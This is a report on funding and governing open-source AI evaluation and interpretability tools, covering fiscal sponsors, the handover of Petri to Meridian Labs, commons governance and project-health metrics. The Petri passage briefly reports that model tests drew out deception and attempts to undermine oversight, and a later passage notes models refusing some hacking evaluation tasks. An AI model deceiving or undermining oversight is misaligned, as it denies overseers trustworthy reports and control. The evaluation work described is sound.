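A funder who wants to pay for two years of upkeep needs someone to sign the contract. Most open-source projects aren't legal entities, so they can't sign anything, open a bank account or own their name. A maintainer can do these things personally, but the grant may then count as their taxable income, and the project can lose its accounts when they leave. Software foundations and fiscal sponsors, both often called hosts, can do these things instead.

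### What a host does

A host typically holds a project's money and trademark, and sometimes its web address and account passwords. It signs contracts for grants, servers and events. Some hosts also employ staff and set minimum rules, for example on how a project chooses its maintainers.

A host can also give competitors neutral ground. In the early 2000s, other companies were reluctant to build products on Eclipse, a programming tool, because IBM controlled it. IBM handed it to an independent foundation in 2004.

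Most American hosts are either charities or trade associations. A charity must serve the public, and donors can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income. A trade association serves its members' shared business interests and is harder for charitable funders to support. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, set up one of each. Its charity manages scientific and open-source projects, and IBM and Meta each provide a founding co-chair.

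### Apache, the Linux Foundation and smaller hosts

Four well-known hosts differ in how they raise money and what they ask of a project.

| Host | Where its money comes from | What a project needs to join | What it usually doesn't provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Software Foundation | Donations and company sponsorship; projects pay nothing | The Apache licence, transfer of its name and a trial period | Developers' pay |
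| Linux Foundation | Company memberships, events and training | An open licence, open governance and often companies willing to pay | Developers' pay, with a few exceptions |
| NumFOCUS | A share of projects' income (up to about 15%), sponsors and events | A scientific use, open governance and a code of conduct | Regular salaries for maintainers |
| Software in the Public Interest | 5% of each project's donations | An open licence and a contact who can speak for the project | Staff to help run the project |

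Apache is a full foundation. A new project enters the Apache Incubator, where experienced members mentor it. It graduates once it can publish releases correctly and attract contributors who don't all depend on one employer. People take part as individuals, so a company can't buy a seat on a project's committee. Apache pays for servers and legal help, but volunteers and people paid by their employers write the code.

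The Linux Foundation hosts hundreds of projects and smaller foundations, and companies openly pay for a say in how those projects and foundations spend their money. It employs a few developers, including Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, but most people who work on its projects have other employers.

NumFOCUS sponsors scientific software projects such as NumPy and pandas, and offers them administration and small development grants. Software in the Public Interest is a lighter fiscal sponsor that mostly handles money and legal ownership. Open Source Collective, which holds ESLint's donations, is similar but charges a 10% fee. None of these hosts guarantees a project an income, and the Farama Foundation had only volunteers to repair OpenAI's Gym.

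### Joining a sponsor with a $100,000 grant

Suppose a charity offers $100,000 to the two maintainers of an interpretability library, but can only pay other charities. The maintainers apply to a fiscal sponsor that charges 10%. The sponsor checks the library's licence and purpose, and asks the maintainers to form a small committee to approve spending. They add a third member from another organisation so that they don't have to approve each other's invoices.

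The maintainers then choose between two common agreements. In comprehensive sponsorship, the library becomes part of the sponsor, which owns its name and money and is legally responsible for its work. In a grantor-grantee agreement, the library has its own company or association, and the sponsor passes grants on to it. The maintainers have neither, so they choose comprehensive sponsorship.

The funder signs the grant contract with the sponsor and pays it $100,000. The sponsor keeps $10,000 and sets aside $90,000 for the library. Each month the maintainers send invoices, the third committee member approves them and the sponsor pays. At ESLint's rate of $80 an hour, $90,000 buys 1,125 hours, or about 28 weeks of full-time work. The sponsor keeps the accounts and files the tax returns, but the maintainers still have to write the progress report and find the next grant.

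A sponsor that charges 10% takes it from the whole grant, so maintainers who need $100,000 for the work should ask for $111,111. If running their own charity would cost $15,000 a year in bookkeeping, insurance and legal advice, the sponsor costs less as long as the library raises less than $150,000 a year.

A graduate student could have the university receive the grant. American universities often charge overheads of at least 50% of a project's direct costs on federal grants. At 50%, the university would keep $33,333 of the $100,000, though private funders usually pay a lower rate. The student might also have to leave any unspent money with the university after graduating.

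### Do foundations help projects last?

In *The Role of Foundations in Open Source Projects* (2018), Javier Cánovas Izquierdo and Jordi Cabot examined 89 software foundations. Many only promoted free software or dealt with legal matters, and were not involved in projects' daily work. They concluded that projects still need their own rules for development and contributions. They did not measure whether projects do better with foundation support.

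Apache's Incubator offers more data because some projects graduate and others retire. In *Sustainability Forecasting for Apache Incubator Projects* (2021), Likang Yin and colleagues used records of who changed which files and who emailed whom to predict which projects would graduate. Their models were at least 93% accurate within eight months of a project's arrival. But most projects that leave the Incubator graduate, so a model that always predicted graduation would usually be right. Apache also considers a project's activity when deciding whether it can graduate, so activity is bound to predict the result to some extent.

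Graduation is also an imperfect measure of survival. Zipkin, a tool for finding delays in large computer systems, left the Incubator without graduating in 2019 because its developers preferred to run it themselves, and they carried on. Some graduates later become inactive, and Apache moves them to an archive called the Attic.

More importantly, all of these projects had joined Apache. Comparing graduates with retired projects may help mentors spot trouble early, but it can't show what would have happened to either group without Apache.

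Comparing Apache's projects with projects outside it has another problem, because foundations prefer to admit healthy ones. Suppose 50 strong projects and 50 weak ones apply to a foundation. Without help, 80% of the strong ones and 40% of the weak ones would survive for five years. The foundation admits 40 strong projects and 10 weak ones, then does nothing for them. Of the projects it admitted, 72% survive, compared with 48% of those it rejected, so the foundation appears to have raised survival by 24 percentage points.

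The two Redis forks show how hard it is to separate these effects. Valkey had a foundation and Redict didn't, but Valkey also had salaried developers from the start. A better study would match projects with similar activity over a year or two, then compare those that joined a foundation with those that didn't. Until someone does this, the best reason to join is a specific need, such as receiving a grant or protecting the project's name.

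### When the host is in trouble

A host can also run out of money. On 28 February 2024, the Open Collective Foundation, an American charity and fiscal sponsor to more than 600 groups, announced that it would dissolve by the end of the year. It stopped accepting donations for them in mid-March, and the groups had until 30 September to spend their money or move it to another sponsor. Groups that employed staff through the foundation also had to find them a new employer. The foundation said its business model could not support the complex services it offered and the fees it paid for the Open Collective website. The website and Open Source Collective are separate from the foundation, and both continued.

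Small projects are hard for any sponsor to afford. A 10% fee on $10,000 of donations is $1,000, which pays for 12.5 hours of work at $80 an hour. Those hours have to cover a year of checking the project's invoices, keeping its books and answering its questions. A project choosing a sponsor should therefore be wary of one that offers many services for a very low fee, and should ask how much money the sponsor has in reserve. The agreement should also let the project move its money, name and accounts to another host.

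Larger foundations have money problems too. The Python Software Foundation owns Python's name and runs PyPI, the site from which researchers install Inspect. It is also the fiscal sponsor of smaller groups, including the one behind the web framework Flask. In August 2025 it paused its grants to community events and groups because it had reached the year's spending limit early. That October it turned down a $1.5 million grant that the National Science Foundation had recommended for its security project. The terms would have barred the Python foundation from promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in any of its work, including work the grant didn't fund.

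The grant was large for an organisation with 14 staff and a yearly budget of about $5 million. In January 2026 Anthropic pledged the same amount over two years, mainly for security. That is about 15% of the foundation's budget each year, so the foundation will have a gap to fill if Anthropic doesn't renew.

### How Petri moved to Meridian Labs

Anthropic released Petri, its tool for testing models in simulated conversations, in October 2025. *Petri* reports that in a trial on 14 leading models, 111 starting instructions drew out behaviour such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

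In May 2026, when version 3.0 of Petri was released, Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic wrote that the move would help ensure Petri "remains independent of any AI lab", so that people inside and outside the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. Mitchell (2026) points out in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic gave up direct control of a tool it relies on for its own assessments.

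Meridian can now accept a correction from another AI company without asking Anthropic. But changing the owner doesn't remove every possible bias. Anthropic's researchers designed the original scenarios and scoring, and a Claude model used as the judge may give other Claude models more favorable scores. A researcher can check for bias in the judge by having models from two companies score the same transcripts.

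The handover has at least kept the tool in development. Meridian Labs' release notes list further versions up to 3.0.9, with changes that let researchers reuse saved model responses and select particular built-in scenarios.

Anthropic compared the move with its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software. The protocol went to a new umbrella organization there, the Agentic AI Foundation. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists eight founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, at $350,000 each, or $2.8 million in total.

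Anthropic gave both projects to separate organisations, but the two hosts suit different purposes. Competing companies all benefit from a protocol that works with everyone's products, so it makes sense for them to pay for it and run it together. If they did the same with an evaluation tool, they would be funding and governing a test of their own models. A nonprofit without company members avoids this but has to find money elsewhere.

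It isn't clear who funds Meridian or sits on its board. Anthropic doesn't name them in its announcement or mention whether it will pay for Petri's development, and Mitchell's report doesn't include this information either. The announcement shows that Petri has a separate owner, but not that the owner is independent. Meridian could clarify this by publishing the names of its board members and funders, and the share of its income that comes from AI companies.

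Avoiding company money might not satisfy every critic. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much AI safety work. A mix of funders would make it harder to identify Meridian with any one group.

### Who looks after Inspect

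Meridian also develops Inspect with AISI. According to AISI, Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is a founder of Meridian. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists him under both organisations, along with two other authors from Meridian.

The code for *Inspect*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is in a UK government account on GitHub, so AISI controls the main repository, even if Meridian's staff write much of what goes into it. The documentation lists both organisations as developers, but its recommended citation lists only AISI. Mitchell's statement that Meridian hosts Inspect is therefore only partly right.

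The work on Inspect's extensions is easier to divide. Shortly before Petri changed hands, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) listed 20, of which seven came from Meridian, six from AISI itself and seven from others. AISI provided three of the five sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted code. Meridian's extensions included tools for charting results and running many evaluations at once.

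Even here, it can be unclear who made a tool. Inspect Scout searches the records of evaluation runs. Dubois and colleagues used it to investigate unexpectedly low scores on hacking tasks and found that models had refused some of them. The list of extensions credits Scout to Meridian, but the UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* calls it "our" tool, built in close collaboration with Meridian. This hardly matters while the two organisations cooperate, but if they disagreed about a release, or one of them closed, users would need to know who could make decisions about the tool.

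AISI could lose its funding. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) warns that political support for AISI has weakened and that a government could dismantle it quickly. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, gave $100,000 to a think tank to defend Britain's AI safety work, so it has some reason to stress the danger. If AISI closed, Meridian's developers could continue from the open code, but they would need AISI to transfer the GitHub account and web address or have to move users to a copy, as Gym's maintainers did.

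If Meridian closed instead, AISI would still have its own engineers and a strong reason to keep Inspect working. But having two organisations protects Inspect less if both rely on the same few people. Inspect has had more than 240 contributors, though that number doesn't show how many could take over from Allaire. A written agreement on who would receive each account if either organisation withdrew would also help.

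### Should alignment tools share one host?

A shared host could handle contracts and accounts for several tools, and find a new maintainer when one leaves. It might also employ an engineer to work on several libraries that are each too small to hire anyone. At present, even closely related tools have different stewards. For example, AISI and Meridian develop Inspect, while Generality Labs runs Inspect Evals.

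Fees from a few tools wouldn't support a new foundation. If five tools each raise $100,000 a year and pay 10% of it in fees, the foundation receives $50,000. That probably wouldn't pay for a full-time administrator, let alone legal advice or an engineer. Twenty such tools would bring in $200,000, which is a more realistic budget, but few alignment tools raise $100,000 a year. An established fiscal sponsor already has accountants and lawyers, and can spread their cost over many projects.

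One host would also be a single point of failure. If it closed, as the Open Collective Foundation did, every tool would need a new host at the same time. If critics came to see it as partisan, their distrust of one evaluation could spread to all the others.

Researchers can get some of the benefits without a shared host. Apollo Research's *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) explains that converting evaluations to partners' frameworks had been "quite painful". Adopting Inspect was meant to reduce that work and didn't require a shared legal host. Dubois and colleagues' paper likewise has authors from seven organisations.

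Evaluation results can also share a format. Founders Pledge notes that a model can get different scores on the same benchmark because researchers don't record the test conditions. It gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, whose 400 members include people working on a common format for evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted the format. Someone has to maintain the format, but tools with different owners can all use it.

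A small interpretability library therefore has little need for an alignment foundation, and could join an existing fiscal sponsor when it receives a grant. A specialist host like Meridian makes more sense for evaluation tools, because someone with technical knowledge has to judge changes that affect companies' scores. Even a specialist host should agree in advance on another organisation that could take over the tools.

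## Rules for governing a shared tool

A host can hold a tool's money and own its name, but the people who share the tool still need rules for dividing whatever is scarce, such as the maintainers' time. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, showed that many groups sharing a resource had made such rules work by themselves. For decades, most economists who wrote about shared resources had assumed that users couldn't do this.

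### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the proceeds from selling it but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else who uses the pasture. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding cattle until the grass is gone. Hardin's remedies were private property, or laws and taxes that most of the people affected agree to. Many readers concluded that the only options were to sell the pasture or put the government in charge.

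Hess and Ostrom (2003) object in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* that Hardin treated every jointly owned pasture as open to everybody. A village can keep strangers' cattle out and limit each family's herd. The economic models that followed Hardin also assumed that users never talk to each other or try to change the rules, but real neighbours often do.

Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies for comparable ones. Eighteen of the 25 irrigation systems run by farmers performed well, a higher share than among the 12 run by governments. Thirty-three of 44 groups of fishers had their own rules about who could fish where. The samples are small, and governments may have taken on the harder irrigation systems, but these cases are enough to refute the claim that users always fail to manage what they share.

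Ostrom first looked for particular rules that the successful groups had in common. She gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. Instead she described eight broader features, which she called design principles, that were typical of long-lasting systems and missing from failed ones:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who get more out of the resource put more in.
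3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
4. The users, or people who answer to them, check the state of the resource and how others treat it.
5. Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, small groups run their own parts within larger ones.

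About two-thirds of the studies in a later review of more than 100 supported these principles.

### Which resource runs out

Domenech Burin cites studies that compare digital infrastructure to shared grazing land. The comparison fits the code itself poorly, because code is a public good. Hess and Ostrom's framework divides knowledge into ideas, artifacts and facilities. Levine, a contributor to their later book on the subject, says artifacts include articles and databases, while facilities include libraries and laboratories. In an evaluation repository, a scoring method is an idea, the file that implements it is an artifact, and the servers that run it are a facility, the only one of the three with limited capacity.

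Maintainers' attention is limited too. Hardin also described the tragedy of the commons in reverse, where people put something harmful into a shared resource, such as sewage into a river. Careless pull requests fit this description well. Suppose a contributor would need an hour to check a pull request, and sending it unchecked takes up two extra hours of the maintainer's time. If the contributor is one of 200 users who benefit equally from that time, they save an hour by skipping the check, and their share of the loss is 36 seconds.

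Secret test questions can be used up too, because each time a researcher sends them to a company's model, somebody may keep a copy that ends up in training data. If each test carries a 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak after 50 tests is 64%. The researcher gets a useful score, but everyone who relies on the benchmark shares the risk.

Ostrom's principles therefore apply to reviewing time, computing budgets and secret questions, but not to copies of the code.

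### What happened to 107,747 software projects

In *Internet Success*, Schweik and English (2012) used Ostrom's approach to study why some open-source projects keep going and others don't. They began with 107,747 projects on SourceForge, then the largest site hosting such projects. They counted a project as successful in its first stage if it published a release, and in its second stage if it had at least three releases over six months or more and more than ten downloads. They generally counted a project as abandoned if it fell short of either standard and had published nothing for a year.

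| Status in 2006 | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before a first release | 37,320 | 35% |
| No release yet, but less than a year old | 13,342 | 12% |
| Abandoned after a first release | 30,592 | 28% |
| Released, but too early to judge | 10,711 | 10% |
| Successful after a first release | 15,782 | 15% |

In 2009 they also wrote to the administrators of 50,000 projects and got 1,403 replies (under 3%). Before the first release, the best predictor of success was how many hours the respondent, often the only developer, put in. Clear goals, good documentation and a good website also helped. After the first release, users mattered more. 76% of successful projects had more than 1,000 downloads, compared with 28% of abandoned ones. Successful projects also received more bug reports and more help from outsiders, and were more likely to have gained a developer. The type of licence and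 the programming language made little difference.

The definition of success depends partly on downloads, and people prefer to download software that somebody maintains, so popularity may be a result of success as well as a cause. A more serious weakness for anyone interested in upkeep is that a project with three releases in 2002 and none since would still count as successful in 2006. The study is therefore better evidence about how projects get established than about how they last.

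Schweik and English's findings on rules only partly fit Ostrom's theory. In most projects, successful or not, one leader made the main decisions, contrary to her third principle. But 58% of the projects in the second-stage survey had a single developer, who had nobody to share decisions with. Formal rules were somewhat more common in successful projects, perhaps because growing teams need them, although the programmer Eric Raymond had argued that every added requirement drives contributors away. Schweik (2013), in *Sustainability in Open Source Software Commons*, still advises leaders to keep rules few and informal until the team grows, and notes that very few projects in the data had ten or more developers.

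### Rules in Apache's emails

Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues (2022), in *Open Source Software Sustainability*, looked at rules in more detail, using 253 projects that had left the Apache Incubator, 204 by graduating and 49 by retiring. They trained a language model to search 1.2 million emails for sentences that stated a rule or norm, such as how long a vote would stay open. It picked out 313,140 sentences, but in a test, about a third of its picks were mistakes, and it missed about a third of the real ones.

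People in the graduated projects wrote more of these sentences, but they also wrote more emails overall. Yin and colleagues tested whether the amount of discussion about rules in recent months helped predict later changes in who worked with whom and on which files, and vice versa. They found a link in 31 of 72 tests. This method can't show whether the discussion increased or reduced activity, and something else, such as an approaching release, could affect both.

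One of their cases shows how a rule can lead to upkeep. In July 2011, developers of the HCatalog project had to vote on their first release. While preparing for the vote, they checked the installation process, reported missing files and wrote release notes. But a single case can't show how often this happens, and neither study tested all eight of Ostrom's principles.

### A shared evaluation repository

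Suppose 15 organisations share a repository of AI safety evaluations. It has two paid maintainers, a computing budget of $5,000 a month and a set of secret questions. The organisations could turn the principles into the following rules.

Anyone may copy the code and report faults, but only approved people may submit new evaluations, spend the computing budget or see the secret questions. Inspect Evals already requires approval for pull requests. In 2016, a developer of Airflow, a program for scheduling computing jobs, offered the project his own test servers if he could choose who had access. The project accepted after discussing whether Apache's rules allowed it.

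Organisations that submit evaluations should help review other people's. If 15 organisations each submit four evaluations a year, and each evaluation takes five hours to review, reviewing them all takes 300 hours. For each evaluation submitted, the repository could require the submitter to do the first four hours of review on somebody else's, which would leave the maintainers with 60 hours. This rule is hypothetical, though curl's limit on open pull requests has a similar aim. Small fixes should be exempt. When a newcomer to Apache's Jena project asked whether he had to sign a contributor agreement, a developer told him that a contribution as small as his didn't need one.

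To change a rule, the maintainers post a proposal and the 15 organisations vote. Apache projects vote on releases, and one such vote in the ODF Toolkit project stayed open for 72 hours and needed at least three votes in favour. AI companies whose models the repository tests should be able to comment on proposals but not vote on them, because voting would give them a say over their own scores.

An automatic test runs every evaluation each month and publishes the results. It would catch crashes but miss faults like the corrupted GPQA answers in EleutherAI's harness, so a member of a different organisation also reads a sample of the logs. The maintainers publish what each organisation spent on computing and who has used the secret questions. Apache's Incubator similarly requires regular progress reports from its projects.

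When an evaluation breaks, its author gets 30 days to repair it. After that, the maintainers label it broken, and after 90 days they remove it from the main list and invite someone else to take it over. Apache contributors similarly voted in 2015 to retire the project Kalumet, then passed useful parts of it to other projects. People who send careless work first get an explanation, then a limit on submissions, then a suspension. Gradual penalties make less sense for leaking secret questions, because nobody can undo a leak. Anyone who leaks them deliberately should lose access immediately.

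If a company believes an evaluation scores its model unfairly, it first asks the author to correct the problem. If they can't agree within two weeks, one maintainer and two people from organisations with no stake in the result decide and publish their reasons. A group that still disagrees can fork the code. Sharma and colleagues write that technical disagreements rarely lead to a permanent split, and that some divided projects, such as Node.js and io.js, later reunited.

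For a software project, the outside authority is usually a host or funder, and the project's agreements with them should protect its right to make its own rules. Apache allows less freedom, since projects in its Incubator accept some of Apache's rules in exchange for help.

Specialists in hacking tests and specialists in deception tests could each run their own section, while the whole group controls the file format, the budget and access to secret questions. The Rust programming language has sub-teams responsible for different parts of it. Apache also has layers of approval. After HCatalog's developers voted on its release, the Incubator's leaders still had to approve it.

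The organisations should write all this down so that newcomers can follow the rules. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, a 2025 study, says the usual place is a file called GOVERNANCE.md. *Governance in Practice* (2026) uses a method that splits a rule into five parts: who it applies to, whether they may, must or must not act, what the action is, when the rule applies, and what happens if it isn't followed. A rule with all five parts might read, "An evaluation's author must repair it within 30 days of a failed test, or the maintainers will label it broken." The organisations should also expect to edit the file, because *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026), a study of three deep-learning communities, found that projects revise their rules repeatedly.

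### Strangers, and the cost of rules

The farmers and fishers Ostrom studied often lived near each other for years and could see who broke the rules. Users of a research tool may be anonymous, and many leave after one project, so what worked for those groups may not work for them. Her own research gives some support to this objection, because people who didn't know each other and couldn't communicate overused shared resources much as the pessimistic models predicted.

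Most users only download the code and need no governing. The people who submit evaluations or spend the computing budget are a much smaller group, and they can talk to each other. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, letting people talk reduced overuse even though nothing bound them to their promises. Schweik and English also found that the members of most multi-person development teams trusted each other, although many had never met in person.

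This is less reassuring about strangers who send one AI-generated report and disappear, since they can easily evade a ban like curl's. A project dealing with them has to rely more on approving people in advance than on punishing them later, which will turn away some good newcomers.

Making and enforcing rules also takes time. Hess and Ostrom point out that this work benefits everyone in the group, including those who didn't help. Each user may therefore wait for someone else to do it, as with any other upkeep. If running the repository's rules takes eight hours a month, that is about half an hour for each of the 15 organisations, but nearly a fifth of the available time for a lone maintainer with ten hours a week. A small library may need only a page that explains what the maintainer will accept and how soon to expect a reply. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' workshop also warned that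 creating a core group of representatives can concentrate power and divide a community.

Writers on knowledge commons disagree about how closely shared knowledge resembles pastures and fisheries. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts that the comparison is useful but stresses that shared knowledge is fundamentally different. Sustaining Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* notes that a commons in Ostrom's sense has a group that manages it, and that nobody knows how well her principles work for electronic resources that people can reuse without limit. Applying her principles only to resources that run out avoids much of this difficulty, but it doesn't prove that the principles work for software.

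Attention also differs from fish because a maintainer who gets fewer requests may still quit, whereas fish stocks can recover if people take less. Yin and colleagues borrow the phrase "collective inaction" for the danger in open source that too few people do the work. The review rule would help by moving 240 hours of work a year to the submitters, but somebody would still have to pay the two maintainers for everything else.

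## Measuring which tools matter and which are failing

A funder who can afford two maintainers has to decide which tools get them. That requires measuring separately how much other work depends on each tool and what condition the tool is in. A harness that hundreds of researchers use may already have enough paid staff, and a library that nobody maintains may have no users left. Money for upkeep does the most good when a tool is in poor condition and a lot of other work depends on it, and a score that combines the two measurements can make such tools hard to find.

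### Downloads, dependents and PageRank

Downloads are the easiest measure of importance to find, but many come from automated systems that reinstall software every time they test a change. If one lab's system installs a library 200 times a day, it adds 73,000 downloads a year, while 1,000 researchers who each install it once a month add only 12,000. Pepy, a site that tracks downloads of Python packages, counts 3.7 million downloads of Inspect in 30 days, but its breakdown by version implies about 24 million in the last quarter, or 8 million a month. The number of people using Inspect is unlikely to have changed that much. The most downloaded version was an old one, which suggests that a few automated systems were set to install that specific version.

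Other software leaves hardly any record of its use. *the mismeasure of open source* (2026), a blog post by a developer who has supplied data to most efforts to score open-source projects, mentions a listing that put curl at 10,000 downloads a year. Curl has billions of installations, but most people get it through channels that don't report downloads.

A second measure is the number of dependents a package has, which are the other packages that need it to run. This number varies greatly with how programmers in each language package their code. JavaScript developers publish many tiny packages, so one that pads text with spaces can have tens of thousands of dependents. A C library inside every web browser may have a few dozen, because C programmers often copy the library's code into their own projects without declaring it anywhere a program could find it.

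PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, also gives more weight to dependents that are themselves important. It models a person who starts at a random package, repeatedly moves to a random dependency of the current package, and occasionally jumps to a new random package. A package's PageRank is the share of time this person spends there in the long run. A package with one dependent can therefore outrank a package with 50, if thousands of others rely on that one dependent.

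These measures often rank packages differently. Across PyPI, Tsakpinis and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between downloads and PageRank (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). PageRank is a poor measure of an evaluation harness's importance because few packages depend on one, even if many safety results do.

### The Criticality Score

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a Criticality Score that combines ten signals into a number, normally between 0 and 1:

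score = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ [αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))]

Sᵢ is the project's value for a signal, αᵢ is the signal's weight, and Tᵢ is a threshold above which a higher value adds nothing to the score. Because of the logarithms, going from 10 contributors to 100 counts about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Securing Critical Projects WG's *criticality score* gives the number of contributors and the number of dependents a weight of 2 each. The tool estimates dependents by counting mentions of the project in other projects' commit messages, a method its developers admit is "hack-ish". The project's age, the number of organisations its contributors belong to, its weekly commits and its comments per issue each have a weight of 1. Recent releases, closed issues and updated issues each have a weight of 0.5, and the time since the last update has a weight of −1.

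These weights add up to 8.5, and using that total reproduces the published score of 0.991 for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* uses a total of 9.5 in its worked example, so it gives a sample project a score of 0.841 when the correct score is 0.941.

A bigger problem is that most of the signals measure activity. Suppose a four-year-old interpretability library has 100 contributors from two organisations and 500 mentions in commit messages. It gets five commits a week and 12 releases a year. In the last 90 days its maintainer closed 50 issues and people updated 80, with an average of two comments per issue. It scores 0.57, but then the maintainer leaves and all activity on the project stops for a year. Its score falls to 0.33, though just as many researchers use it. A funder working down a list of the most critical projects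 would be less likely to reach the library just when it needs help.

### How neglect spreads through PyPI

Tsakpinis and colleagues kept the two questions apart and then combined the answers. They collected data on 718,750 PyPI packages and about 2 million dependencies between them in February 2026. For condition, they used a score from 0 to 10 for recent maintenance. They defined a package's impact as:

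impact = change in its maintenance score × number of packages that rely on it

The second number includes indirect dependents and the package itself. Suppose package A has a score of 4 and 1,000 dependents, while package B has a score of 9 and 5,000 dependents. Raising both scores to 10 would have an impact of 6,000 for A and 5,000 for B, so A is better to improve. If both scores fell to 0, the loss would be 4,000 for A and 45,000 for B, so B is more important to protect.

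The researchers ranked packages by both kinds of impact and took enough from the top of each list to cover 80% of the total. This required only 730 packages, or 0.1% of PyPI. They then tested existing ways of choosing packages to see how much of the total each would cover.

| Selection | Packages | Share of possible improvement | Share of possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest modelled impact | 730 | 80% | 82% |
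| Highest PageRank | 730 | 70% | 85% |
| Tidelift (full support only) | 277 | 23% | 39% |
| Ecosyste.ms funds | 97 | 26% | 38% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 28% | 37% |

GitHub Sponsors does badly for the number of packages it supports, though the study counted a package as supported if its owner had ever received a donation. The Ecosyste.ms funds cover slightly more of the possible improvement than Tidelift with about a third as many packages. The packages in the first row were bound to do well, because the researchers chose them to maximise the same measure they used to judge the other rows. A fairer test of the Ecosyste.ms funds would compare their 97 packages with the model's top 97.

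The model also assumes that support raises a package's score all the way to 10, and that the increase matters as much to indirect dependents as to direct ones. Tsakpinis and colleagues present these assumptions as simplifications, not predictions of what support would achieve. The concentration is probably real, since much of PyPI relies on a few packages, but the exact figure of 80% depends on the model.

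For alignment research, the model would be most useful for finding weak components that the tools depend on. DepScope, a site that rates packages, lists 105 dependencies for Inspect, and a failure in one of them could stop an evaluation. Helping the maintainers of such components may take some effort, because only 34% of the 730 high-impact packages had a donation link, although 97% had contact details.

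### Activity as a sign of condition

CHAOSS (Community Health Analytics in Open Source Software), a Linux Foundation project, defines standard measures of a software project's condition, including new and closed issues, commits, new and merged pull requests, contributors, and releases. Domenech Burin used these measures to study the effects of German public funding.

The definitions help researchers count the same things, but the counts can be hard to interpret. More new issues may mean a project has more users or more bugs. Domenech Burin notes that fewer commits may mean a project needs less upkeep, and that more disclosed vulnerabilities may mean people have become better at finding them.

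AI-generated issues make the counts even harder to interpret. Suppose users file 20 issues a month and the maintainers close 15. AI agents then start filing 40 worthless issues a month, which the maintainers close immediately. New issues rise from 20 to 60 a month, closed issues from 15 to 55, and the share closed from 75% to 92%. The project looks busier and more efficient, but the backlog of real issues still grows by five a month, and the maintainers have less time to work on it.

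The maintenance score in the PyPI study comes from OpenSSF's Scorecard, a program that runs 18 automated checks on a code repository. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard for GitHub Repositories*, set out the formula for its "Maintained" check:

score = 10 × (commits + issue activity) / (90 / 7)

The formula covers the last 90 days, and the result is rounded and capped at 10. Issue activity includes only issues and comments from the project's own members. Six actions give a score of 5, and 13 give a 10. A maintainer who makes 13 commits in one afternoon and then stops working on the project keeps the 10 for almost three months. A maintainer whose only activity is replying "not a bug" to AI-generated reports on 13 different days also gets a 10.

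A finished tool can score 0. Scorecard's documentation gives the example of a library that checks whether a number is even, which should rarely need changes. The documentation advises users to investigate a low score before drawing conclusions, but presumably many don't. In an earlier study of PyPI and npm, about three-quarters of packages scored 0.

One example from alignment is tuned-lens, a library that shows how a language model's prediction develops from layer to layer. Its last release was in July 2023, according to a September 2025 record from ecosyste.ms. The method may need no further work, but the library loads models through other people's software, which keeps changing. The best way to find out whether it still works is to install it on a clean machine and try it on a current model, which takes perhaps an hour and is more informative than checking the release date.

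### Underproduction in Debian

In *Underproduction*, Champion and Hill (2021) looked for software that is maintained much less well than its importance warrants. They studied 21,902 packages in Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers assemble from other people's software. They measured importance by the number of installations on about 200,000 computers whose owners had agreed to share this information, and quality by how quickly Debian's maintainers resolved bugs, adjusting for each bug's severity.

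Champion and Hill did not use the number of bugs, because people find more bugs where they look harder. OpenSSL, for example, had fewer reported bugs before Heartbleed than after. They also included bugs that were still open, because otherwise a package whose maintainers fixed easy bugs in a day and ignored the rest would have looked excellent.

They then ranked every package on both measures, with 1 as the lowest, and calculated:

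underproduction = ln(importance rank / quality rank)

A package with equal importance and quality ranks scores 0. One with an importance rank of 20,000 and a quality rank of 2,000 scores ln(10), or about 2.3. The highest possible score in Debian is about 10.

At least 4,327 packages, or 20%, were underproduced. This is a minimum because Champion and Hill counted a package only if they were at least 95% sure its score was above zero, and many packages had too few bugs for them to be that sure. Desktop software did worst. Of the 30 most underproduced packages, 12 belonged to Linux's main desktop systems and seven more were other desktop tools. The most underproduced package was a program that manages a computer's power settings.

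To check the measure, Champion and Hill looked at how often someone other than the official maintainer had updated a package, which Debian's developers treat as a warning sign. Their model predicts about 0.05 such updates for a package that scores 0 and 0.5 for one that scores 5. This result is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence, because a package with many users and slow repairs is likely to attract outside help anyway.

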